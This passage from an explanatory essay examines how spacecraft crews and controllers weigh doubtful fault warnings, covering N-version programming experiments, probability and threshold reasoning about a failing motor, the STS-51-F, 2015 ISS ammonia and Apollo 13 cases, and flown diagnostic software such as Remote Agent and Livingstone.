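Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their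 outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right results on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

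Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one overlooked a case where three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everybody, and did not blame the specification.

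Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose the technique, objected along with three of his former students. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and said the task was too small to allow much diversity. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own experiments as evidence that independence was possible.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had an average failure rate of 0.07%, lower than the rates the critics had published for their own programs. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the critics had tested for statistical independence. The critics had counted identical faults, but a vote goes wrong whenever most of the programs fail on the same input, even for different reasons. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested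 programs written by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected independence.

The reply is convincing on the narrow point that having different people write the programs doesn't guarantee independent failures. It cannot show how strong the effect would be with professional programmers or large systems, and Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs. Better experiments might not answer this question for the most critical software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such software needs.

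In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs, across different AI systems and programming languages, used the wrong circle to decide whether three points fit within a given radius.

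Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two better programs could easily outvote it. Voting did little to prevent failures from the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement they would have achieved if their failures had been independent, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all three.

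All these experiments tested ordinary programs with a definite right answer, not alarms, diagnostic software or learned predictors, so we can't use their figures to estimate how often an onboard predictor and a ground program would make the same mistake. The experiments are still a reason to expect shared mistakes when both programs rely on the same specification, test data or idea of how a bearing wears out.

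### What a twin computer can check

A second opinion is least independent when it comes from an identical computer on Earth running the same program on the same data. That computer will repeat the warning whether or not the motor is about to fail, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of failure stays at 27%.

The twin is much more useful for testing the first computer. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the NASA-led study, points out that physical wear usually affects one computer at a time. If the first computer is worn, the twin will probably be unaffected.

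Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the computer that issued the warning is corrupted. A working twin would repeat the warning 99% of the time if the first computer is working properly and 5% of the time if it is corrupted. The chance of corruption then falls to 0.6% if the twin repeats the warning and rises to 91% if it doesn't.

If the twin gives no warning, the motor's chance of failing falls to about 4%. That is still slightly above the base rate of 2%, so a reason to distrust the computer does not show that the motor is sound. Learning more about the motor requires other evidence. Similarly, in *2001*, the twin HAL's disagreement is evidence against the ship's computer but not direct evidence about the AE-35 unit.

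A better check on the part would use a separate measurement and interpret it with a different method. Knight and Leveson make a related point about hardware designers, who search for causes that could make several units fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs fail differently.

Some systems avoid having to decide which computer is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the signals turn red if the programs disagree. This works because stopping a train is usually safe. When the onboard AI and the ground disagree, a crew can likewise switch off equipment if doing so causes little disruption, but they can't do this with a motor that keeps the air moving.

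### Buying more information

The crew may also be able to find out more before deciding. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) divide the probability that a patient has a disease into three ranges, separated by two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

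The US National Academies give the example of a heart patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many doctors would skip the test, because they would treat the patient either way.

#### Inspecting the motor

Suppose an astronaut can listen to the bearing, and would hear grinding in 80% of the motors that will fail and 10% of the healthy ones. If the chance of failure before the inspection is 7.5%, grinding raises it to about 40% and a quiet bearing lowers it to about 2%. If it is 26%, grinding raises it to about 74% and a quiet bearing lowers it to about 7%. In both cases the two results put the chance of failure on opposite sides of the 10% threshold, so the inspection is useful.

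On the scale where a replacement counts as a loss of 10 and a failure as a loss of 100, the inspection is worth up to 4.5 in the first case and 2 in the second. It is worth more in the first case because 7.5% is closer to the threshold, which makes the crew's choice less clear. If the inspection itself counts as a loss of 1, it is worthwhile when the chance of failure is between about 3% and 30%. An inspection is therefore worthwhile after the warning, but not routinely at the base rate of 2%.

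A less reliable inspection might be worthless. If the astronaut would hear grinding in half of the failing motors and a quarter of the healthy ones, a quiet bearing would lower the chance of failure only from 26% to 19%, and the crew should replace the motor whatever the astronaut hears. Inspection also has to be safe. Putting a hand on a pipe carries almost no risk, but a spacewalk or opening a sealed unit could be more dangerous than the fault.

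#### Waiting

The motor may fail while the crew waits. If a failure is equally likely at any time in the 72 hours, a motor with a 27% chance of failing has a 9% chance of doing so in the first day. The expected loss from waiting a day is then about 9, nearly as much as the loss from a replacement. The longest exchange of messages between Mars and Earth takes about 45 minutes and adds only about 0.3% to the risk of failure. With a three-day forecast, that is nearly always small enough for the crew to ask Earth before deciding.

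If the motor is still running after a day, that is only weak evidence that it won't fail. Its chance of failing in the remaining two days is about 20%, still above the threshold. Waiting makes sense when it provides a new measurement, such as telemetry that the spacecraft had recorded but not sent, and when the time to effect is long enough to finish the repair afterwards.

#### Swapping in a spare

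A swap protects the spacecraft and can also show where the fault is. If the high current disappears with the new motor, the old motor was probably the cause. If the new motor seems to draw the same high current, the crew should suspect the sensor, the wiring or the equipment that the motor drives. The crew can test the old motor without depending on it, and may be able to keep it as a spare. The risk of a swap is acceptable when the crew has another spare, can reverse the change and is unlikely to damage anything in the process.

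#### Letting the part fail

HAL proposed putting the AE-35 unit back and letting it fail, which can be sensible if the crew first makes the failure harmless. Suppose the crew tests and connects a backup, then runs the suspect motor when nothing depends on it. If these steps reduce the loss if the motor fails from 100 to 15, and the loss from replacing it is still 10, the probability of failure needed to justify replacement rises to 67%. At a probability of 27%, it is then better to let the motor run.

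A controlled failure also gives the clearest test of a forecast, because the motor either stops within 72 hours or doesn't. The crew can risk it only if the backup works, the motor cannot damage anything else as it fails, and the spacecraft can tolerate the interruption. A part whose failure would cut off contact with Earth would rarely meet these conditions.

### When nobody knows the rates

One objection is that real crews and controllers won't have these numbers. *Likelihood ratios* lists uncertain starting probabilities and wide margins of error as limits of the method even in medicine, where doctors have data from many patients. A new spacecraft may have only a few motors of a given type, and perhaps none has ever failed in flight.

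One way to deal with this is to vary the inputs and see whether the decision changes. The table shows the chance of failure after the warning, and then after the ground has said "healthy".

| Change to the example | After the warning | After "healthy" from a well-informed ground | After "healthy" from a poorly informed ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 7.5% | 26% |
| Base rate is 0.5% | 8% | 2% | 8% |
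| Base rate is 5% | 49% | 17% | 47% |
| Predictor catches only 60% of failures | 20% | 5% | 19% |
| Predictor gives false alarms on 1% of healthy motors | 65% | 29% | 63% |
| Predictor gives false alarms on 20% of healthy motors | 8% | 2% | 8% |

With a threshold of 10%, a much lower catch rate doesn't change either decision, but each of the other changes reverses one of them. So for this disagreement, engineers would do better to estimate the base rate and the false-alarm rate more precisely than to argue about how many failures the predictor catches.

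They may not need exact values either. If the other numbers in the example hold, the crew should leave the motor alone in both cases when the base rate is below about 0.7%, and replace it in both cases when the rate is above about 2.7%. How well the ground could have seen the fault matters only between these values.

At the original base rate of 2%, the ground's verdict should stop the replacement only if the engineers would recognise the fault in at least about 73% of failing motors. Even if they cannot give a precise rate, they may be able to judge whether they meet that standard, for instance by looking at telemetry recorded before similar motors failed in ground tests.

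Sometimes the base rate is too uncertain for the arithmetic to help. If the rate for a new motor could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of failure after the warning could be anywhere from 2% to 67%. The crew would then have to choose mainly by what each option would use up or put at risk, and an easy inspection or a reversible swap would be a better first step than using the last spare.

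## How have crews and controllers settled such conflicts in flight?

Controllers seldom have the error rates that the probability rules in the previous section require, so they ask a few standard questions about a doubtful warning. They agree on some of the answers before the flight. Three cases show how well this works: an engine shutdown on the Space Shuttle in 1985, an ammonia alarm on the International Space Station in 2015, and the explosion on Apollo 13 in 1970.

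All three cases involved simple alarms or redlines, not diagnostic software or a learned predictor. They are also a selected sample, because people are more likely to remember a warning that nearly led to disaster or made a crew leave half of a space station than one that a controller explained within seconds. The cases can therefore show how people reason about a doubtful warning, but not how often such warnings are false.

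### The four questions

Two of the four questions Vera lists, on the time to effect and the next worst outcome, help controllers decide what to do while they still don't know whether the warning is true. The other two, on a common cause and confirming cues, help them find out.

It makes sense to determine first how soon the failure would take effect, because that limits the time available for other questions. If toxic gas may be entering the cabin, the crew has to take shelter before anyone knows the cause.

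The next worst outcome is less obvious. *The International Space Station: Operating an Outpost in the New Frontier* (NASA, 2018), a book by the station's flight directors, describes a module with two cooling pumps, each on its own power supply. If supply A fails, pump A stops, and the module then depends on pump B and supply B for all its cooling. Nothing has overheated yet, but if either of those fails too, the module will have no cooling. The controllers might therefore get a cable ready to run pump A from supply B.

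The book also prints part of a training simulation from April 2013 in which the controllers did not follow this reasoning far enough. A data unit in the station's US laboratory had stopped communicating with the other computers. The cooling pump kept running, but the controllers could no longer see the level in the accumulator, a small tank that absorbs changes in the volume of the cooling water. They use that level to detect leaks. It falls if water escapes and rises if another fluid gets in, which could only be ammonia from the cooling loops outside the station.

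The controller for life support noticed that they were "buying into the risk of a next failure" without any leak detection. But the team did not fully understand what they had lost when the data unit failed, so the lead instructor added an ammonia leak to the exercise. No automatic alarm sounded, because the reading that would have triggered one could not get through. The simulated crew smelled the gas and pressed the alarm button by hand. Houston then lost time trying to split the cooling system in two to find the leaking side, which could not have worked because the failed unit also controlled a valve they needed. By the end, the team had vented the ammonia from both outside loops, and the simulated crew had not answered any calls.

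### What flight rules settle in advance

Flight rules are decisions that a space programme writes down before a mission so that nobody has to argue about them during an emergency. The most general rules set priorities, which *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency Response Actions* (Tobias and McMillan, 2023) lists for NASA as crew safety, then vehicle safety, then mission success. Emergency procedures on the station allow the crew to give up a whole module if that keeps them safe. The rules therefore set in advance how much loss from a false alarm is acceptable.

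Other rules are much narrower. In the 2013 simulation, the controller responsible for the station's orientation cited rule B2-359 soon after the alarm. Venting ammonia into space pushes on the station, possibly harder than its gyroscopes can resist. The rule required the team to let the Russian thrusters take over automatically if the gyroscopes might lose control. The team first had to lock the large solar arrays so that the thrusters would not damage them. It did both within a few exchanges, well before it decided to vent anything.

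Rules work best for events that someone has foreseen. According to NASA's book, most real failures are ones that controllers did not anticipate or do not completely understand at first. Rules can still help them decide what to protect and which precautions to take, but are much less useful for deciding whether strange readings come from a broken part or a broken instrument.

### STS-51-F and the drifting sensors

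The shuttle Challenger lifted off on mission STS-51-F on 29 July 1985 with seven people on board. Each of its three main engines had a fast-spinning fuel pump, and two sensors measured the temperature of the gas leaving the pump's turbine. Because a very hot pump could mean that the engine was about to explode, the engine's computer would automatically shut the engine down if the temperature passed a redline.

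NASA published two accounts within weeks of the flight. Most of the times in the table come from NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985). The landing options come from NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), in the Johnson Space Center's newsletter. (The newsletter puts the failure at 3:41 ten seconds earlier.)

| Minutes and seconds after liftoff | Event |
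|---|---|
| 2:00 | Sensor A on engine 1 begins to fail, and its reading starts to drift |
| 3:41 | Sensor B on engine 1 fails |
| 5:43 | Sensor A's reading passes the redline, and the computer shuts down engine 1 |
| 6:06 | The shuttle starts burning off propellant to reduce its weight |
| 7:00 | The shuttle could now reach Europe on a single engine |
| 8:00 to 8:10 | It passes the point where it could lose another engine and still drop its fuel tank safely |
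| 8:13 | The reading from sensor B on engine 3 passes the redline |
| 8:16 | That reading leaves the range that the computer accepts as plausible |
| 9:42 | The two remaining engines shut down as planned |

#### Why the computer accepted a false reading

The sensors were very thin platinum wires whose electrical resistance rises with temperature. Engineers knew that such wires break, and they had given the computer two checks to avoid acting on a bad one. A reading had to be above the redline in three successive samples, taken a second apart. It also had to be plausible, and the mission report gives the upper limit as 2,900 degrees Rankine, or about 1,340°C.

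Each check catches a particular kind of sensor fault. Requiring three samples rules out a momentary spike, and the plausibility limit rules out a broken wire, which usually gives an absurd value. The computer detected that sensor B on engine 1 had failed and ignored it, which left only sensor A to protect the engine, and sensor A was drifting. A slow drift can stay above the redline for many seconds without reaching the plausibility limit, and during that time its readings look just like those from an overheating pump. Sensor A's reading passed both checks, and the computer shut down a healthy engine.

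Having two sensors did not help much, because they were the same type and both failed. Sensors of this type had also failed on earlier shuttle flights.

Other readings contradicted the high temperature. If the pump had really been running hot, it would have needed more power, and a valve would have moved to send it more oxidiser. The valve did not move, and the engine's discharge pressures were normal. According to NASA's newsletter, both the engine computer and the ground monitored those pressures. So the computer had at least one reading that did not confirm the overheating, but the redline evidently did not depend on it.

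The shutdown came only just late enough for the shuttle to reach orbit. If it had come a few seconds earlier, the crew might have had to land at Zaragoza in Spain. Controllers in Houston chose an "abort to orbit", continuing to a lower orbit than planned. The shuttle began burning off propellant 23 seconds after the engine stopped.

#### "Limits to inhibit"

The crew had a switch to inhibit the redlines so that a high temperature reading would no longer stop an engine. After engine 1 shut down, the shuttle's software automatically inhibited the redlines on the other two engines in case more sensors failed. At about seven minutes, Houston had the crew turn the redlines back on. The shuttle could now reach a runway in Europe on one engine, so losing another engine was less dangerous than letting one explode.

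A little over a minute later, the shuttle had gone too far to lose a second engine and still dispose of its fuel tank safely, so it had to reach orbit, and it needed two engines to get there. Then a sensor on engine 3 failed. According to the newsletter, the engine's other sensor then gave a reading close to the redline. Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, called "limits to inhibit", which meant the crew was to turn the redlines off again. The flight director repeated the call, and an astronaut in Houston radioed it to Challenger.

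Howard had the same temperature data as the engine computer, but she could answer all four questions better than it could:

- The time to effect was a few seconds, since three high samples could be enough to stop the engine. Nobody had time to study the data.
- The next worst outcome was the loss of a second engine, with no safe way to abort the flight.
- A common cause was likely. Three of the six temperature sensors had now failed, and a weak type of sensor was a better explanation than several failing pumps.
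- The confirming cues were missing. Howard said afterwards that the readings from the engines had looked good when the sensor on engine 3 failed.

The newsletter emphasises the next worst outcome. The computer had no information about where the shuttle could still land. Its redline reflected its designers' fixed judgement that stopping a hot engine is safer than running it. That judgement was right at seven and a half minutes but probably wrong at 8:13, even for the same temperature reading.

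Turning the redlines off was also risky, because the crew and controllers would then have had to notice a real overheating themselves and stop the engine by hand. The newsletter describes this as a gamble that a trained person could react as fast as a computer. That seems optimistic, given that a call had to pass through three people before it reached the crew. If engine 3 had really been about to explode, a manual shutdown might well have come too late.

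Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, said that Howard's call potentially could have saved the shuttle, but that it was very difficult to know whether the sensor would really have shut down engine 3. NASA's mission report supports his caution, since it records that the engine's other sensor stayed within its limits. If the computer needed both working sensors to pass the redline before it acted, engine 3 would have kept running without her call. However, Howard could not have known at 8:13 what the second sensor would do next, and her decision was a good one on the information she had.

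Challenger finished its climb 110 feet per second, or about 0.4%, short of its target speed. Further burns raised the orbit, and NASA later extended the mission by a day. Because of the earlier failures, engineers had already been developing a better sensor, which they planned to fly in August.

### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

The station's outside cooling loops carry ammonia, and the loops inside the US modules carry water. A thin barrier separates the two fluids in a heat exchanger. If the barrier broke, high-pressure ammonia could enter the water loop and then leak into the cabin. Tobias and McMillan call this the least likely of the station's emergencies and potentially the worst. Even brief exposure can kill, and nothing on board can remove enough ammonia from the air. At the very least, the crew would lose the US half of the station.

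NASA and its partners therefore made the response much more cautious in 2012. They added software to detect an ammonia leak automatically and raised the warning to the highest alarm level. Crews learn to assume that any unexplained toxic atmosphere alarm means ammonia. They put on masks, go to the Russian modules, which have no ammonia systems, and close the hatch behind them. Because a leak can harm the crew very quickly, the flight rule is that nobody looks for a cause until the crew is safe.

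#### The crew takes shelter

The alarm sounded at 2:49 a.m. Houston time on 14 January 2015, according to NASA's book. (NASA's daily report gives 3:58 a.m. Houston time, but that may be a time zone error, because news reports put the alarm at about 4 a.m. on the US East Coast, or 3 a.m. in Houston.) The station's software immediately turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules to keep any ammonia from spreading.

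The crew had good reason to doubt the alarm, because dust stirred up by people working nearby had set off smoke detectors several times in the preceding days. The commander, Barry Wilmore, had reminded his crew that the next alarm could still be real. He writes in the book that when he saw the light for toxic gas, he first thought it couldn't be right, but a moment later he was shouting for masks.

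After moving to the Russian segment, the crew measured the air there and found no ammonia. Meanwhile, controllers in Houston looked for signs that would confirm a leak and did not find the ones they expected. CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015) reports that the controllers briefly called off the evacuation. The Moscow Times (2015) adds that the crew went back into the US segment.

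#### A misleading confirming cue

Houston then saw a slight rise in cabin pressure. This looked like a much better sign of a leak than the original alarm, because ammonia entering the cabin would add gas to the air. Controllers sent the crew back to the Russian segment, powered down equipment, and stopped an outside pump to reduce pressure in the ammonia loop.

The station's programme manager, Michael Suffredini, said that at first it had looked like "a no-kidding pressure increase". But the engineers later suspected that shutting down equipment had caused the change. If so, part of the response to the alarm had produced evidence that seemed to confirm it. A confirming cue is useful only if it is independent of the alarm and of everything people and software have done in response. Stopping fans, closing vents and switching off warm equipment can all change the readings inside a spacecraft.

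#### Finding the data unit

The engineers eventually traced the alarm to one of the station's data units, which relay readings between equipment and computers. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) identifies it as the second such unit in the Node 2 module. According to SpaceNews, William Gerstenmaier, then head of human spaceflight at NASA, said the unit's failure produced false data that happened to match the signs of rising pressure in an accumulator.

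The onboard software and the controllers in Houston both received readings that came through this unit. Their agreement at the start therefore added almost nothing, just as two forecasts that use the same drifting sensor don't confirm each other. The two explanations differed in what else ought to be true:

| Evidence | If ammonia was leaking | If the data unit had failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
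| Reading from the water loop | Rises | Can rise | It rose |
| Air in the Russian segment | May contain ammonia | Contains none | No ammonia |
| Cabin pressure | Rises | Doesn't rise by itself | A slight rise, perhaps from the shutdown |
| Reading after restarting the data unit | Stays high | Can return to normal | It returned to normal |
| Air in the US segment | Contains ammonia | Contains none | No ammonia |

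The evidence in the first row did not show which explanation was right. The clean air in the Russian segment was also fairly weak evidence, because the vents and hatch had been closed to keep ammonia out. Controllers ran better tests when they restarted the unit and started a pump in the water loop. The most direct test came at about 2:06 p.m., when the crew returned to the US segment in masks and sampled the air.

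By then the crew had been out for about eleven hours (the book gives nine). A NASA spokesman had said about four hours after the alarm that no data suggested a real leak. Houston thus kept the crew in shelter for roughly seven hours after it had begun to think the alarm was false. This was reasonable, because waiting only delayed a day of experiments, while a mistake could have killed three people. Suffredini said that the station had lost no research.

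The case is often told as a success for the ground, which on the whole it was, but the controllers changed their minds twice and at one point sent people back towards what they soon afterwards thought might be a real leak. They had practised ammonia leaks many times, but never this failure, which engineers had not considered credible. A program limited to a list of known faults would have had the same difficulty, because the true cause would not have been on the list.

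In the 2013 simulation, a failed data unit hid a real leak, while in 2015 a failed data unit produced signs of a leak that did not exist. A controller who had learned only to distrust alarms, or only to distrust the absence of alarms, would have been wrong in one of the two cases.

### Apollo 13 and the opposite error

On 13 April 1970, when Apollo 13 was most of the way to the Moon, one of its oxygen tanks exploded. The crew heard a bang and reported an electrical problem. In Houston, several readings became abnormal almost at once. One oxygen tank appeared to be empty, and two of the three fuel cells that supplied electricity and water seemed to have stopped.

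In the familiar account of the next few minutes, controllers first suspected their instruments. The electrical system controller told the flight director that they might have an instrumentation problem. This was a sensible application of the common cause question, because so many separate parts seemed very unlikely to fail together, and a measurement fault would explain all the readings.

An explosion would also explain the abnormal readings. Looking for a common cause narrows the possibilities to single events, but one of those may be a real failure that damages many things. The better evidence came from outside the suspect instruments. The crew had heard the bang, and the spacecraft kept moving in ways that its thrusters had to correct. About fourteen minutes after the explosion, the commander, Jim Lovell, looked out of a window and saw gas escaping into space, which made an instrument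 fault very hard to believe.

In both 1970 and 2015, controllers used much the same reasoning to attribute a confusing set of readings to a fault in the electronics, but they were right only in 2015. Before dismissing readings that look impossible, somebody therefore needs a measurement or observation that an electronics fault could not have affected. On Apollo 13, only the crew could provide the clearest such evidence.

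It is hard to say how much harm the early suspicion did, because nobody could have saved the tank after it exploded. The crew survived partly because controllers had already thought about a worse outcome than they expected. NASA's book describes an earlier simulation in which instructors disabled the main spacecraft. Afterwards, the controllers began to consider using the lunar module as a lifeboat. The situation seemed so unlikely that they wrote no detailed procedures, but they had rough ideas ready when it happened.

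### Working out the reserve time by hand

The station's drill for a loss of air requires the crew to forecast how long they can stay. An alarm sounds when the cabin pressure drops below a limit, or when it is falling too fast and has already fallen by a set amount. The crew then estimates what flight controllers call the reserve time, which is the time until the pressure reaches 490 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), when some important equipment stops working. People begin to risk a shortage of oxygen at a slightly higher pressure, so the crew also watches for symptoms.

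The onboard computers calculate the reserve time, and the crew calculates it as well, with a hand-held pressure gauge, a watch and printed charts. The formula that Tobias and McMillan give is equivalent to:

reserve time = (P ÷ r) × ln(P ÷ 490)

Here P is the current pressure in mmHg, r is how fast it is falling in mmHg per minute, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula uses a logarithm because air escapes through a hole more slowly as the pressure drops. If the rate of loss is proportional to the pressure, the pressure falls exponentially, and the formula gives the time when it reaches 490 mmHg.

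Suppose the gauge shows 760 mmHg, which is normal pressure at sea level, and the pressure has fallen by 10 mmHg over the last five minutes. The rate is then 2 mmHg per minute:

reserve time = (760 ÷ 2) × ln(760 ÷ 490) = 380 × 0.439 = 167 minutes

A straight-line forecast, like the earlier one for the motor, would give only 135 minutes because it doesn't account for the leak slowing down. A small error in the reading would also change the result. The reserve time would be about 185 minutes if the true fall was 9 mmHg instead of 10, and about 152 minutes if it was 11. Measuring for longer would make the estimate more precise but use up some of the reserve time.

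The crew recalculates the reserve time as they look for the leak. They close off the station part by part, but never shut a hatch between themselves and their return vehicle. If they cut off half the air and the leak is still on their side, the pressure falls about twice as fast, and the reserve time drops from 167 minutes to about 83. Once it is ten minutes or less, they stop searching and retreat to a place they know is airtight. At 760 mmHg, a leak of about 33 mmHg per minute would leave them only ten minutes from the start.

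Tobias and McMillan write that the crew does the calculation by hand because the number is important and the crew may not be able to reach a working computer. Houston may also be out of contact, so under the procedure the crew leads the response, and controllers double-check the calculations when they can.

The hand-held gauge also has the advantage of not depending on the station's sensors or data units, so a fault like the one in 2015 would make the two answers differ. A cautious crew could then work to the shorter time while taking another reading. The check is only partly independent, because both calculations use the same formula. If the hole were growing, both would give too long a time, and the crew would discover this only by measuring again.

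None of this would work on a much smaller spacecraft. Tobias and McMillan estimate that a loss of air that takes six and a half hours on the station would take less than ten minutes on Orion, which has about 2% of the station's volume. Orion's crew therefore starts putting on spacesuits immediately instead of looking for the leak, and the spacecraft feeds gas into the cabin for up to an hour to give them time to finish.

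## What happened when diagnostic software flew?

The alarms in the cases above followed fixed rules. Since 1999, NASA has also tried software that diagnoses faults by comparing telemetry with a model of the equipment or with past data. Very few real faults have occurred while this software was running in flight. Much of the evidence comes from injected faults, which are false readings that engineers feed in to imitate a failure, and some of the best-known results come from programs that ran on the ground.

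### Livingstone on Deep Space 1

Deep Space 1 was a NASA probe that tested new technology. In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took over part of its operation for two short periods. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three parts. A planner turned broad goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, into a schedule. An executive carried out the schedule by sending commands. Livingstone, the diagnostic part, compared those commands and the sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to infer the state of each component.

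Livingstone could also suggest a repair, which the executive could carry out without approval from the ground. No other diagnostic program in this section had as much authority. The spacecraft's ordinary fault protection kept running as a backup. Remote Agent had slightly more sensitive thresholds, so it would respond to a fault first. If Remote Agent took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault instead.

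The equipment faults were all simulated. In one, the camera's power switch seemed to be stuck on. Remote Agent tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, concluded that the fault was permanent, and made a new plan that left the camera on. In another, the spacecraft seemed to be pointing slightly the wrong way. Livingstone inferred that one of two thruster valves was stuck closed, but not which one. A different steering mode would work in either case. According to McHale, the software also correctly distinguished failed devices from failed sensors.

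#### The deadlock

Engineers on the ground ended the first run because of a fault in Remote Agent itself. At about 7 a.m. California time on 18 May, nearly a day after the start, they noticed that it had not sent the planned command to stop the ion engine. The spacecraft was healthy, and most of the software still seemed to be working. The engineers sent direct commands to gather more data, then stopped the experiment.

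The engineers found the cause that afternoon. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other, which is called a deadlock. It could happen only if events came in an unlucky order, which had never occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Livingstone's diagnoses played no part in the deadlock, but a crew would still have lost the use of them and might have taken the lack of warnings as a sign that all was well. The engineers noticed the problem because they knew which command to expect.

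More testing might not have caught the deadlock that occurred in flight. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that, early in the software's development, an automatic checking tool had found five errors in how simultaneous processes interacted. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. The deadlock in flight had the same structure as one of these errors.

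The Remote Agent team quickly wrote a fix, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. They approved a new six-hour run with the known error still in the software. This was sensible, since the deadlock was unlikely to recur in six hours and the team had a contingency procedure ready. A rushed fix might have added an unknown error.

#### Two mismatches

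During the second run, on 21 May, Remote Agent had the wrong estimate of the ion engine's state because an important reading was lost in transit when the engine was due to start. The software had no routine for requesting the reading again. The error did no harm, and the run met the experiment's remaining objectives. With a different engine or at a worse time, though, an engineer who had the missing reading would have had to overrule a program that had drawn the correct conclusion from the data it received.

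The first run had a milder mismatch. The onboard planner searched much longer for its first plan than it had in a ground test the day before, which worried the team because conditions were supposed to be the same. The search times differed because the two computers had different files of target asteroids. A disagreement between an onboard computer and its twin on Earth can therefore come from a harmless difference in their data.

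### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing-1

In 2004, NASA uploaded Livingstone 2, a new version of the Livingstone diagnostic software, to Earth Observing-1, a satellite that took images of the Earth. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman explain in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that the software monitored the imaging instruments and the data recorder. It reported its diagnoses but could not act on them.

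The team defined 17 scenarios with injected faults and successfully tested 16 of them on the satellite. In one, a lack of power kept an instrument's cover from opening, and Livingstone 2 correctly diagnosed a fault in the power supply instead of the cover. When a failed part and a failed sensor would produce the same readings, it listed both and ranked them by likelihood. In two scenarios, new readings later contradicted one of its two explanations, and it dropped that one.

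Livingstone 2 then monitored normal operations for a total of 143 days, with about 15 imaging sessions a day. No real fault occurred in the equipment it covered, but it gave two false alarms:

- It saw the recorder's readings change during a radio contact, but had not received the command that caused the change.
- The satellite's processor was fully loaded, which delayed the message about another command. Livingstone 2 saw a motor's power come on before it learned that the satellite had ordered this.

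The engineers explained the second false alarm by comparing the times in the log with a recording of the processor's load. Both false alarms, like the error on Deep Space 1, came from missing or late information rather than a broken sensor. So when an onboard diagnosis looks wrong, it makes sense to check early whether the software knew about every recent command.

Livingstone 2 also had limits that matter for predicting failures. It could detect sudden faults but not forecast gradual ones. It could not estimate how serious a fault was or how long it would take to do harm, the time to effect that controllers ask about. Once it had reported a fault, it usually kept reporting it until someone shut the program down, even if the fault had gone away.

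Meanwhile, much simpler software on the satellite was allowed to take action. If the battery's charge fell below 70%, for example, a limit check could switch off equipment and put the satellite into a safe state. Operators could disable any check that gave too many false alarms.

Kurien and R-Moreno (2010), in *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, write that no spacecraft project adopted Livingstone in operations after these two flights, nor, to their knowledge, any other model-based diagnosis. They had worked on the flights and concluded that some of their assumptions about its benefits had been wrong. One general difficulty is that onboard diagnosis helps only if a fault occurs, the ordinary fault protection handles it badly and the ground cannot deal with it in time. On many missions that combination may never arise.

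### The Inductive Monitoring System on the ground

NASA's Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) learns from past telemetry which combinations of readings are normal, then measures how far new readings are from those combinations. In *Data Mining Applications for Space Mission Operations System Health Monitoring*, Iverson describes tests on data from the space station and the Shuttle. IMS ran on the ground in these tests and had no authority over either spacecraft.

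#### The station's gyroscopes

Four large gyroscopes control the station's orientation, and one failed on 8 June 2002. *Station gyro fails* (2002) reported that there had been "little advance warning" and that the crew heard a growling noise as the gyroscope spun down. Iverson later trained IMS on a month of normal telemetry from before the failure, then ran it on the telemetry that followed. The readings began to look abnormal more than 14 hours before the gyroscope failed. NASA Spinoff's *Information Technology* gives the lead time as nearly 15 hours.

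This is the best-documented case in which such software might have detected a problem before controllers did, but the evidence is indirect. Iverson already knew about the failure when he ran the test, and a replay of one failure cannot show how often IMS would give false alarms in ordinary months. Most of the abnormality came from high vibration, which people can also notice. In October 2006, controllers turned off another gyroscope after it vibrated excessively several times, according to *ISS gyro shut down* (2006). A fairer comparison would give IMS and the controllers the same live data and record which raised the alarm first.

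IMS did not predict when the gyroscope would fail, either. The 14 hours could be measured only after the failure. An engineer watching the score rise that morning could not have used it to tell whether the gyroscope had hours or months left.

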